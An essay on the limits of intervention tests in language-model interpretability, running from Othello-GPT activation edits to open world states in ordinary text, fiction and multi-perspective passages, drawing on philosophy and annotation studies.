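# Undefined World States in Open-Ended Text and the Limits of Intervention Tests on Language Models

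## What does an intervention test need in order to have a right answer?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for each word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Between input and output, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Training doesn't label these numbers, so finding out what the network has learned about the world behind its text requires working out what they encode. One experiment for this purpose is an intervention test, in which a researcher changes the activations to encode a different state of the world, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the output fits the new state.

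Researchers intervene on a network because the easier method, a probe, can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. A probe is a small classifier that reads one chosen fact from the activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the fact is already known, stores the activations, and trains the classifier to recover the fact from them. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain enough information to work out the fact, but the network may still not use it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe the simplest way this can happen, in which the activations fall into two parts, the probe finds the fact in one part, and the later layers compute the output from the other. This is also a practical concern, because with enough activations, even a weighted sum can pick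 out some simple aspect of the world that the network ignores.

A good score can also come straight from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, went back to a well-known result in which probes read the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama-2, a language model. For places in New York City, the published probes explained 22 percent of the variation in location with the smaller version of the model and 36 percent with the largest. Garg then predicted the same coordinates from counts of short letter sequences in the place names, with no language model involved, and explained 33 percent. Borough names and numbers in the strings may account for the whole result. (For places across the world the probes did clearly better than the letter counts, so the problem is local.)

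This matters most to people who hope to learn about the world by inspecting a network that predicts it well. Biologists already claim, for instance, that networks trained on protein sequences encode protein structure. Garg's check on scGPT, a network for gene activity in single cells, shows how such claims can be overstated. In one human dataset, a probe scored 0.81 out of 1 for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. Sequencing depth alone, a technical property of the measurement, scored 0.60. Researchers also supply the labels that train a probe, so the probe tells them nothing new about those examples. Inspecting the network could, however, show which facts it relies on when it predicts well. That requires causal evidence, which researchers can get by changing a fact inside the network and observing what happens.

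### The Othello-GPT experiment

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran the test on the game Othello, where they could check every answer. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour, so a list of moves does not directly show each disc's current colour. A disc that black placed on move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 30.

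Othello-GPT was a small network with the architecture of the GPT language models. It had eight layers, with 512 activations per layer at each position in the sequence, and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square outside the central four. It was trained to predict the next move in records of 20 million games, whose moves were legal but otherwise random. It was never given the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal in 93.29 percent of cases before training and 0.01 percent after. A second copy, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions in 5.17 percent of cases. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

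They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, got at least 20 percent of squares wrong. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 26 percent wrong.

The edit runs the probe's training backwards. In training, the activations stay fixed and the probe's weights change until its reading matches the true board. For the edit, the weights stay fixed and the activations change until the reading matches a board of the researcher's choosing. Write $x$ for the activations, $p_\theta$ for the probe, $B'$ for the chosen board, and $\mathcal{L}$ for a measure of the mismatch between the probe's reading and $B'$. Each step is then

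$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The new board $B'$ differed from the actual board $B$ in a single square, typically one disc flipped from white to black. The researchers made the change at the most recent move, starting from a middle layer and repeating it at each later layer, since the later layers otherwise draw on information from before the edit.

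To compute the score, they worked out which moves would be legal on $B'$. If there were $N$ of them, they took the $N$ squares the network rated most probable and counted as errors the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. They did this for 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. As a baseline, they scored the network's unedited predictions against the edited board. The baseline averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable positions and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

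These figures count each mistake twice. The list of predictions is as long as the list of legal moves, so each illegal move in the first leaves out a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6 positions in 100 produced any mistake, and an average of 0.06 means at most 3 in 100.

### What later work found

Tests of this kind began with this result, and most later work has confirmed its core. One early doubt, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), was that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board by itself. Later researchers removed much of that doubt by showing that a linear probe is enough, and that edits along its directions work, once the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) repeated the linear edits on networks that had learned several variants of Othello.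 They found that a probe trained on one variant could edit the board of another almost as well as that variant's own probe.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, among them GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal top predictions less than 0.1 percent of the time. The authors also compared the activations of different models and found similarities between 69 and 97 percent after alignment, which they regard as stronger evidence than the original study offered. I would put less weight on it than that

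The models in Yuan and Søgaard's comparison had trained on only 20,000 games each, and at that stage 27 to 38 percent of their top predictions on the random games were illegal. Yuan and Søgaard also did not edit any activations, so their result shows what the networks encode but leaves open which of that information they use.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, made edits with three methods and scored the output from −1, where it fits the old board, to +1, where it fits the new one. On standard Othello, all three methods raised the score from −0.93 to above +0.8. The researchers then tested a simpler variant in which discs never flip, so every game fills the same checkerboard and a disc's colour follows from its square. A probe reads this board perfectly, even from a network with random weights, but no edit to a disc's colour had any real effect,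 and the best score was −0.93. The network never needed colour as a separate fact, so changing it in the activations did not change the output.

A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, though. In another variant without flips, where colour still matters for legality, all three methods at first failed on single discs. One of them reached +0.86 when the researchers fitted it to a single point in the game, so the network could respond to an edit that the earlier attempts hadn't found.

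A successful edit is also limited evidence. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during a game, to about 7 percent by move 58. It also cites a finding by Vafa and colleagues that the version trained on championship games predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. An edit that works at one position therefore does not show that the network treats identical boards the same way.

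### The five requirements

Every one of these verdicts, good or bad, depended on knowing what the network should have done. The original experiment relied on five things:

1. a function from transcript to state, which gives the actual board after any list of moves;
2. an edit target, the board that the changed activations are meant to encode;
3. a continuation rule, which gives the correct next moves for a board;
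4. a way to write the edit into the activations;
5. a score that compares the network's output with the moves the continuation rule allows.

A test is well-posed if the edit target and the correct outputs are defined before anyone runs it. In Othello, the rules of the game define both. Chawla and colleagues define a game as a starting board, an update rule that turns a board and a move into the next board, and a validation rule that assigns to each board its set of legal moves. The starting board and the update rule together give the function from transcript to state. The moves alone don't determine the state, because in one of their variants only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip, so the same list of moves leads to a different board.

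The rules also determine the edit target, because they define a board as 64 squares, each empty, black or white. Each of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible boards is a complete description. When Li and colleagues flipped the disc on one square, the other 63 kept their values, so they didn't have to decide what else would have been different. They needed the whole board because a move's legality depends on entire lines of discs, and knowing that one square is now black isn't enough to determine which moves are legal.

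In Othello, the validation rule is the continuation rule, which determines the legal next moves. Applying it requires both the board and whose turn it is, because many moves that are illegal for one player would be legal for the other. The rule must also give different answers for the old state and the new one. Brodjian and colleagues therefore left out every edit that did not change the set of legal moves, since a network that followed such an edit and one that ignored it would produce the same output. If the games are random, the rule also gives exact probabilities, because every legal move is equally likely. For championship games it gives only the legal moves, because the rules of the game do not determine how often an expert would choose each one.

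The unreachable boards show most clearly that the right answers come from the validation rule rather than the training games. No game can arrive at such a board, so no collection of games, including the 20 million used for training, contains an example of what follows it. Anyone can still work out the legal moves by checking which moves to empty squares would trap a line of discs, because the validation rule applies to a board whatever its history. In the standard game, more than half of the single-disc edits that Brodjian and colleagues tried led to unreachable boards, and the edits worked about as well there as on reachable ones.

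The 2025 definition by Li and colleagues expresses the same idea in an equation. Let $z$ be the activations, $g$ the probe, $f_2$ the part of the network that turns activations into output, and $h$ a function that extracts the relevant aspect of the output, such as the list of top moves. The state that $g$ reads is causal if

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z)).$$

The left side of the equation is what the network does, and the right side is what it should do given the state, where $\varphi_2$ is the continuation rule. The paper that gives the definition suggests checking the equation on activations that no input produces, which an edit to an unreachable board is likely to create. Without an independent $\varphi_2$, the right side is undefined. A researcher could still edit the activations and watch the output change, but could not tell whether the change was correct.

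The experimenter, rather than the game, supplies the other two requirements, a method for making the edit and a way to score the result. The edit can be made with gradient steps, added vectors or learned maps. The score can count errors or measure distances between probabilities, but either calculation requires the correct answer as an input.

Othello is a closed domain, a setting whose possible states and rules are all specified in advance. An intervention test in a closed domain can have a right answer even when the network's input doesn't reveal the full state. Brodjian and colleagues also built a simulated world of two moving discs, which the network receives only as a row of pixels. Different arrangements of the discs can produce the same pixels, so the pixels do not always determine the state. But the simulator kept a record of where the discs were, so the researchers could move a disc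 in the simulator, let it compute the next frame, and compare the network's prediction with that frame. The state can therefore be known either from a state function that works from the transcript or from a record kept by whatever produced the transcript.

Ordinary text usually comes with neither a complete state nor an update rule. The sentence "Maria left the restaurant without paying" leaves open whether she forgot, a friend had already paid, or the restaurant was giving away free meals, and no update rule settles which. If a researcher wants to edit the activations so that Maria did pay, the target specifies one changed fact but not the rest of the state, and many next sentences would suit both versions.

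Writing the edit and scoring the output are less of a problem in principle, even for a network that handles ordinary prose. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing the neuron at zero made the network produce negative text, and fixing it at one made it produce positive text. Human readers judged only the tone of the results. They had no complete state of affairs to compare the text with and no list of permitted continuations. For ordinary text, the requirements in doubt are the function from transcript to state, the edit target and the continuation rule, all of which Li and colleagues could take from the rules of Othello.

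## How can a text leave the state of its world open?

Suppose a language model reads the passage "Anna told Ben that the bank was closed. He went anyway." To run an intervention test on it, a researcher would first have to write down the state, as Li and colleagues did for each Othello board. The passage leaves at least five facts open:

- which kind of bank it was, a business that keeps money or the side of a river
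- who "he" is, Ben or some other man
- whether the bank really was closed, since Anna may have been lying or mistaken
- the hour
- the town

Unlike a list of Othello moves, which fits only one board, the passage fits many states. If the researcher allows two answers to each of the first three questions and rounds the time to the hour, it fits 2 × 2 × 2 × 24 = 192 states, not counting the possible towns.

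A state is underdetermined if there is a correct one but the text does not settle which it is. A researcher can sometimes get it from another source, such as the simulator's record that Brodjian and colleagues used. A state is undefined if there is no correct one, so no other source could supply it.

### Silence, ambiguity and vagueness

The passage doesn't state the hour or the town. If a neighbour of Anna's wrote it in a diary, the man set out at a particular hour, which a witness or a doorbell camera could supply, so the hour is underdetermined. If a teacher made up the two sentences for a grammar lesson, there was no such hour, and that part of the state is undefined. The words are identical, so a function that takes only the text as input can't distinguish the two cases. It would also need information about where the text came from.

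A world state only has to include the facts that matter, so most of what a text leaves unstated looks harmless. Ben's shoe size, for example, probably won't affect the next sentence. The rules of Othello determine which facts matter, but in prose almost any fact can start to matter. The hour is irrelevant until the next sentence has a night guard stop Ben at the door, so a researcher who leaves the hour out of the state is guessing about how the passage could continue.

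The passage is also silent on whether the bank was closed, since it reports only what Anna told Ben. (Whose version should count is a further problem, which arises whenever a text contains several points of view.)

An ambiguous word makes the function from text to state return several descriptions, each with its own blanks, whereas silence leaves blanks in a single description. The reading of "bank" also affects what the rest of the passage means. If it is a river bank, "closed" might mean that the council has fenced off the path. If a researcher then edits the activations from "closed" to "open", words about fishing should become more likely on the river reading, and words about cash on the other. Until the researcher picks a reading, the edit has no correct outputs. Usually the writer had one reading in mind and could reveal it, so the state is underdetermined. If the writer intended a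 pun, however, there is no single correct reading, because the writer had both in mind.

A word such as "near" or "rich" is vague because it has no clear border. If the passage had described the bank as near without giving the distance, learning that it was 900 metres away might still not settle whether it was near. Epistemicist philosophers hold that every vague word has a sharp border that nobody can locate, which would make the answer underdetermined. Others hold that no such border exists, so the answer is undefined in borderline cases. Even "closed" has borderline cases, such as when the doors are locked but a clerk is still serving the last customers. Of the obstacles so far, vagueness interferes least with a test, because a researcher can choose an edit that avoids borderline cases, such as moving the bank from 50 metres away to 50 kilometres.

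### What is true in a story

Fiction has no world behind the text that anyone could check, but readers still agree on many things that a story never states. For example, they agree that Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, and that it would take him longer to walk from Baker Street to Waterloo than to Paddington. *Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) gives an account of how such things can be true in a story.

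Lewis's account uses possible worlds, which are consistent ways things could be that settle every question. Because a storyteller pretends to report known facts, Lewis considers the set $F$ of worlds in which somebody tells the very same story and knows it to be true. García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* sets out three rules that Lewis built on $F$. The strictest counts a sentence as true in the story only if it is true in every world in $F$. This rule counts too few sentences as true. For example, it excludes "Holmes has two nostrils", because he has three in some of those worlds.

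The next rule brings in resemblance to the actual world. Write $w <_{@} v$ for "$w$ differs less from the actual world than $v$ does", $F_{\varphi}$ for the worlds in $F$ where the sentence $\varphi$ is true, and $F_{\neg\varphi}$ for those where it is false. Then, provided $F$ is not empty, $\varphi$ is true in the story if

$$\exists w \in F_{\varphi}\;\; \forall v \in F_{\neg\varphi}:\; w <_{@} v.$$

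Holmes has two nostrils because some world where he does is closer to ours than any world where he has a different number. The remaining rule makes the same comparison, but measures closeness to worlds that match the shared beliefs of the community the story came from.

These rules can give different answers for the same text. In *Crime and Punishment*, Katerina Ivanovna has flushed cheeks and a bloody cough. Blumberg and Holguín (2024), in *Fictional Reality*, count it as true in the novel that she has tuberculosis, although Dostoevsky did not know that a bacterium caused the disease. The bacterium is part of the story if we compare the story with the actual world, but presumably not if we compare it with the beliefs of Dostoevsky's first readers. Lewis did not choose between the rules because he thought each fitted the way some people talk about fiction. Later philosophers have not settled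 the matter. On one proposal, everything that is really true is also true in a story unless the story excludes it, which could make Donald Trump's 2016 election a fact in the Holmes stories. García-Carpintero reports that one philosopher finds this absurd and another accepts it.

None of the rules answers every question. *Truth and Fiction in Lewis's Critique of Meinongian Semantics* (Jacquette, 2015) quotes Lewis asking whether Holmes had an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he first met Watson, and what Inspector Lestrade's blood type was. Holmes has an odd number of hairs in some of the closest worlds and an even number in others, and neither group of worlds is closer than the other. Lewis concluded that it is absurd to suppose such questions have answers. On Lewis's account, then, the state of Holmes's world is defined for Holmes's profession and nostrils but undefined for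 the number of his hairs.

This gives a researcher a kind of function from text to state, but it needs a second input (the actual world, or a community's beliefs) and returns many worlds instead of one. Later text can also overturn its results. Arthur Conan Doyle had Sherlock Holmes die at the Reichenbach Falls in an 1893 story, then revealed in a 1903 story that Holmes had survived. In Othello, by contrast, later moves never change what the board was at move 30.

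A story can also contradict itself. One passage in the Holmes stories puts Watson's only war wound in his shoulder, and another puts it in his leg. No possible world fits both, so $F$ is empty, and by Lewis's definitions everything would then be true in the stories. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, cuts an inconsistent story into consistent fragments. He had earlier proposed to count as true only what is true in every fragment, which gives Watson a wound but leaves its location open. In the postscripts he prefers to count whatever is true in at least one fragment. It is then true that the wound was in the shoulder, and true that it was in the leg, but not true that it was in both. These truths don't describe any possible world together, so they can't serve as a world state. If a researcher tried to edit the wound's location from the shoulder to the leg, it would already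 be true that the wound was in the leg.

Blumberg and Holguín reject the idea that some questions about a story have no answer. Their main example is the television series *JAG*, which ends with a coin in mid-air. The toss will decide which of two engaged characters, who have jobs in different countries, resigns. If the writers never thought about how the coin landed, then on Lewis's account "the coin landed heads" isn't true in the story, because it is true in only some of the relevant worlds. Viewers who know the ending can work this out, so they should be sure that heads isn't true in the story and have nothing left to wonder about. Yet it seems reasonable for them to wonder how the coin landed, admit that they don't know, and put the chance of heads at one half. If the coin had been twice as likely to land heads as tails, they could reasonably think that it landed heads.

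Blumberg and Holguín conclude that each story has exactly one world, which settles everything, including the number of Holmes's hairs, which even Doyle could not have known. If they are right, fictional states are underdetermined. They consider the objection that a viewer who learns that the writers left open how a coin landed may reply that there is no fact about it. They answer that "fact of the matter" is a half-technical phrase, and that nobody would naturally tell a curious viewer to be certain that the coin did not land heads.

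Their evidence is mostly their own judgements about which sentences sound acceptable, and a defender of Lewis can explain those judgements differently. In the postscripts, Lewis describes fiction as a game in which the audience pretends to learn facts from the storyteller. Viewers who wonder about the coin may be playing that game, and within it the coin did land one way or the other. García-Carpintero also dismisses the related view that such questions have hidden answers, which he considers even less plausible than epistemicism about vague words. The dispute makes little practical difference to an intervention test, because a researcher could not use an unknowable answer to choose an edit or check an output.

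Some open questions in fiction are easier to work with. In *Blade Runner*, Deckard hunts artificial humans called replicants, and viewers disagree about whether he is one himself. García-Carpintero holds that the film has several correct interpretations, each of which gives a definite answer. He contrasts this with questions like how many hairs Holmes has, which no correct interpretation answers. A researcher could therefore choose an interpretation on which Deckard is a replicant and check whether a model's output fits it. The result would depend on the interpretation chosen, and the film alone would not determine that choice.

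### How far readers disagree

If a text fixed the state of its world, careful readers should mostly agree about what follows from it. Researchers have measured this agreement with a task called natural language inference, in which annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction), or neither (neutral). With the Anna and Ben passage as the premise, the hypothesis might be "Ben went to the bank."

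Annotators who notice that the premise leaves a question open can all choose "neutral", so an open question alone shouldn't cause disagreement. Their labels differ when they disagree about whether the text answers the question. The figures below therefore don't measure how much a text leaves open, since annotators who give the same label may only be agreeing that they can't tell.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) collected about 19,840 judgements on a graded scale from 50 independent annotators, using examples from five existing datasets. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) summarises their finding that in about 20 percent of the examples, the ratings had a substantial second component rather than simply scattering around one answer. The disagreements were also reproducible, so careless clicking does not explain them.

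*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced a larger dataset, ChaosNLI, with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 examples. Of these, 1,514 came from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, two standard collections in which five people had labelled each example. The researchers chose examples on which only three of the five had agreed. The other 1,532 were the whole development set of a task in which annotators choose which of two events better explains how a situation changed, included regardless of how much annotators agreed.

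One SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, which became the official answer. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose neutral. In another example, a person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

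The researchers' quality controls help in estimating how much of this is error. Annotators had to pass a test of five easy examples, on which earlier annotators had agreed more than 95 percent of the time. In the main task, one example in ten was a hidden check of the same kind, and they blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75 percent. For the SNLI and MNLI examples, about 40 percent of applicants failed the entry test and the later checks removed another 14 percent. Those who remained averaged about 92 percent on the easy examples.

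So even attentive annotators gave the wrong label roughly 8 times in 100. The 7 people who thought the woman was definitely listening to music could all have made such slips, but slips can't explain an even split over the parachute. The headphones example also shows that an official label can be wrong because too few people chose it. With 100 annotators, the majority label changed in 25 percent of the SNLI examples and 32 percent of the MNLI examples. These examples were selected for disagreement, and the changes amount to about 4 and 5 percent of the full development sets. In the unselected task, which originally had one label per example, the label changed in 11 percent of examples.

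Some of the remaining disagreement also comes from the annotators. The parachute premise has no obvious double meaning, but some annotators may have taken "definitely correct" to include whatever is very likely, while others required certainty. They could then picture the same scene and still choose different labels. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* points to another cause, the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. It studies sentences like "she began the book", which don't specify whether she began reading or writing it. An annotator who never thinks of writing may report that the sentence specifies which she did. Some disagreement therefore comes from readers who overlook a real gap, and if everyone overlooks it, the labels will show no disagreement.

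*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AmbiEnt, a benchmark of 1,645 examples annotated by linguists. A sentence counts as ambiguous if its different readings support different conclusions. For instance, "The bank was closed" would count because it supports the conclusion that customers couldn't withdraw money there only if "bank" means a financial institution. Crowdworkers judged 90 percent of the dataset's unambiguous rewrites correct, so ordinary readers usually accept the separate meanings once they see them written out. They accepted only 32 percent of GPT-4's rewrites. The examples were chosen to be ambiguous, so neither figure indicates how common ambiguity is, and GPT-4 is too old for its score to represent the models of 2026.

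*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a position paper, reports that research on this task still mostly assumes one true label per example. The paper treats variation in labels as a normal feature of understanding language, and proposes that a system should write out the possible meanings of an ambiguous input and classify each one separately. That would help an intervention test with "bank" and "he", because a rewritten passage could name the riverbank and the man. It would not supply the hour or the town, because adding either would go beyond spelling out what the passage means.

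### Does context settle it?

Annotation studies use very short texts, and one could object that real text rarely stays ambiguous for long. If the previous sentence mentions that Ben needed cash, few readers will think of a river. Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, offers a mathematical version of this idea. A speaker first picks an intention $\theta_0$ and then produces a message $x$ to convey it. A language is unambiguous if the message always reveals the intention, so that $\Pr(\theta_0 \mid x) = 1$. It is $\varepsilon$-ambiguous if every message satisfies

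$$\Pr(\theta_0 \mid x) \ge 1 - \varepsilon(x), \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon(x) < 1.$$

Jiang gives programming languages as an example of unambiguous languages. Natural languages are ambiguous, but he argues that $\varepsilon$ must be small for any meaningful message, since a message that didn't reveal the intention behind it would be useless for communication.

If that is right, ambiguity should hardly disturb prediction. Suppose a model has learned the true probabilities of text. Its prediction for a reply $y$ is then an average over all possible intentions, weighted by how probable each one is given $x$. The wrong intentions have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon(x)$, so they can shift the probability of any reply by at most that much:

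$$\left| p(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x, \theta_0) \right| \le \varepsilon(x),$$

where $p$ is the model's prediction and $q$ is the probability given the true intention. Jiang adds that two independent messages with the same intention have a combined ambiguity of $\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_2$. Two messages with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would then leave an ambiguity of only 0.01.

The multiplication doesn't hold in general. Suppose there are two equally likely intentions and each message fits both equally well. Each message has $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the formula gives 0.25 for the pair, but the correct value is still 0.5 because the messages carry no information about the intention. Context helps only if it bears on the open question, so ten more pages about Anna's childhood may leave "bank" as ambiguous as before.

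Jiang also does not measure $\varepsilon$ for any natural language. His experiments use artificial languages with six intentions and 18 letters. In the unambiguous version, each intention has three letters of its own, and he creates ambiguity by allowing those letters to appear in messages that express other intentions. A small network with the GPT architecture came close to the true probabilities. The gap grew slightly with ambiguity and shrank when the prompt contained more messages with the same intention. These results support the theory for languages built to satisfy its assumptions, but they don't show that English has a small $\varepsilon$. One of those assumptions, that every message expresses a single definite intention, is false for puns.

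The difference between an intention and a world state matters more for an intervention test. Even if $\varepsilon = 0$ for the Anna and Ben passage, so that every reader knows the writer meant a financial bank and meant Ben, the writer may not know whether Anna was right and may never have thought about the hour. Knowing the intention would settle the two ambiguities and reduce the 192 states to 48, with two possible answers about the bank for each of 24 hours. Further sentences could fill in those gaps, but they usually introduce new people and objects. If Ben has an umbrella in the next sentence, the state must also specify whose umbrella it is.

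## Whose world counts when a text contains several points of view?

Suppose a reader knows that the bank in "Anna told Ben that the bank was closed. He went anyway" is a financial institution, and that "he" is Ben. The word "closed" could still describe what Anna believes, what Ben believes, what is true in the story, what the writer believes, or what a reader concludes. These can all differ. Anna may believe the bank is open and be lying to Ben, who may not trust her. If the passage comes from a neighbour's diary, the neighbour may have the facts wrong.

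An intervention test that changes "closed" to "open" therefore has five possible edit targets, and each should lead to a different continuation. The table starts from a version where the bank is closed and everyone thinks so. Each row changes one view and leaves the others unchanged.

| View changed to "open" | What it means for the passage | What should become more likely next |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's | She lied to Ben | Her reason for keeping him at home |
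| Ben's | He didn't believe her | His surprise at finding the doors locked |
| The story's | Anna was honestly mistaken | Ben walking in and speaking to a clerk |
| The writer's, in a diary | The neighbour thinks Anna got it wrong | A remark about Anna's carelessness |
| A reader's | Nothing changes in the passage itself | A reply that Ben could have paid in a cheque |

The same output can be correct for one target and wrong for another. If the model continues with Ben staring at a locked door, the output fits the edit to Ben's belief but contradicts the edit to the story. A researcher who hasn't chosen a target in advance could count almost any change as a success.

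The diary also shows that knowing the facts may not be enough to predict the text. What the neighbour writes next depends on what the neighbour believes about the bank, whether or not that belief is true. A researcher with camera footage of the open doors would know the bank's actual state and could still predict the wrong continuation.

### What writers intend and what readers perceive

Social scientists have already had to separate the writer's view from the reader's. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, asked questions such as whether a polite complaint gets a faster reply. They studied how text affects people, but they also had to define what it means to change one property of a text.

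They use two variables for politeness. $T$ is 1 if the writer intends to be polite and 0 otherwise, while $\tilde{T}$ is 1 if the reader perceives the complaint as polite. $Y$ is the outcome, such as whether the reply arrives on time. Write $Y_{T=1}$ for the outcome when somebody sets $T$ to 1, as opposed to observing that it is 1, and likewise for the other cases. This gives two average effects:

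$$\psi_{\text{writer}} = \text{mean}\left(Y_{T=1} - Y_{T=0}\right),$$

$$\psi_{\text{reader}} = \text{mean}\left(Y_{\tilde{T}=1} - Y_{\tilde{T}=0}\right).$$

One effect comes from telling writers to be polite, which would lead them to write different complaints. The other comes from changing how readers perceive a complaint.

The two effects also require different conditions for estimation. In ordinary records, nobody told the writers what to do. Polite writers may also write more briefly or choose different topics, and a researcher can't observe everything they meant to convey, so a simple comparison mixes politeness with those other properties. The reader's effect is easier to estimate because readers respond to the text, which the researcher also has. Two conditions are enough:

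- The text must account for everything that influences both the perceived politeness and the outcome.
- Complaints that are otherwise alike must sometimes seem polite and sometimes not.

Pryzant and colleagues prove that the reader's effect equals the writer's effect under one further condition, $T = \tilde{T}$, which means that readers perceive exactly what writers intended. They assume this in their simulations with Amazon reviews, which is reasonable because reviewers also give a star rating. The assumption fails for irony, successful lies, and politeness that strikes the reader as cold.

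The first condition is also hard to meet. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, found that a poor approximation of the rest of the language biases the estimated effect of the property under study. Pryzant and colleagues' results vary widely with the adjustments they make. In their study of complaints to a United States financial regulator, they estimated without adjustment that perceived politeness made a reply within 15 days about 3 percent more likely. With their full method, the estimate was about 10 percent.

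Researchers rarely observe perceptions directly, so they often use a classifier's label instead. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the share of texts labelled polite that readers don't find polite, and $\epsilon_1$ the share labelled impolite that readers do find polite. If these shares and the effect are the same for all texts, the result of Pryzant and colleagues reduces to

$$\psi_{\text{label}} = (1 - \epsilon_0 - \epsilon_1)\,\psi_{\text{reader}},$$

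where $\psi_{\text{label}}$ is the effect estimated from the classifier's labels.

If both shares are 0.1, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 8. The formula corrects for errors about what readers perceive, so it doesn't help if readers misunderstand the writer.

The same two quantities, the writer's opinion and the reader's impression, appear in the experiment in which Radford and colleagues found a neuron for the sentiment of product reviews. Andreas (2022) reports in *Language Models as Agent Models* that the neuron's activation predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether the writer's star rating was positive or negative. But when the researchers fixed the neuron and generated new reviews, only readers could judge the tone. The difference hardly matters for most product reviews, but with sarcastic ones, fixing the neuron could succeed by one standard and fail by the other.

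### Does a model have beliefs of its own?

A language model might also have a view about whether the bank was closed. Andreas argues that a model trained on text by many authors has no single set of beliefs, and that it represents the beliefs of whoever is speaking. He describes the production of text in three steps. An agent has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and produces an utterance $U$:

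$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I).$$

The state of the world affects what an agent writes only through the agent's beliefs about it, as with the mistaken diarist. Since authors disagree, a model that predicts text well has to infer from the context what kind of author is writing. Andreas writes that beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context".

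Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions $\mathcal{A}$, another third believe a set $\mathcal{B}$, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles that were not labeled by author. A probe on the activations at the fifth token then identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy.

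That may be as good as any reader could do. If $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ are equally large and share no propositions, and each token is one proposition, an author who believes everything will draw the first five propositions from a single set in 1 article out of 16, and will look like an author who believes only that set. These articles make up about 2 percent of the whole encyclopedia. On those assumptions, the probe's remaining errors come from texts that don't show which kind of author wrote them.

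Andreas also edited the network by setting its initial activations to their average over articles by authors who believe $\mathcal{A}$. The network then produced text of that type 89 percent of the time. This test is well-posed because $\mathcal{A}$ determines which propositions are correct. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, each type of author has a definite list of beliefs, which Andreas specified in advance for this closed domain.

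Larger models also change their answers depending on who appears to be speaking. Andreas describes an experiment with questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 percent of the model's answers were true. The share rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The model's weights were the same each time, and the prompts gave no facts about the questions.

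Model editing tries to change what a model believes by changing its weights so that it gives a new answer to a prompt, such as "London" for the location of the Space Needle. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems, the ninth of which is whether a language model is an agent with its own beliefs or a simulator of many agents. If it is a simulator, an edit without context doesn't specify which agent's belief should change. The edit may then fail in a new text because that text leads the model to simulate a different agent. A poor editing method or a model that can't keep its beliefs consistent could cause the same failure, and the output alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

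Hase and colleagues also present the opposing case, that a model can have beliefs of its own. After the initial training on text, developers usually train models further on human feedback, which rewards answers that are true and don't contradict each other. Some philosophers and computer scientists consider this enough for a model to have beliefs. Hase and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how far such training leads a model to hold a single view instead of simulating authors.

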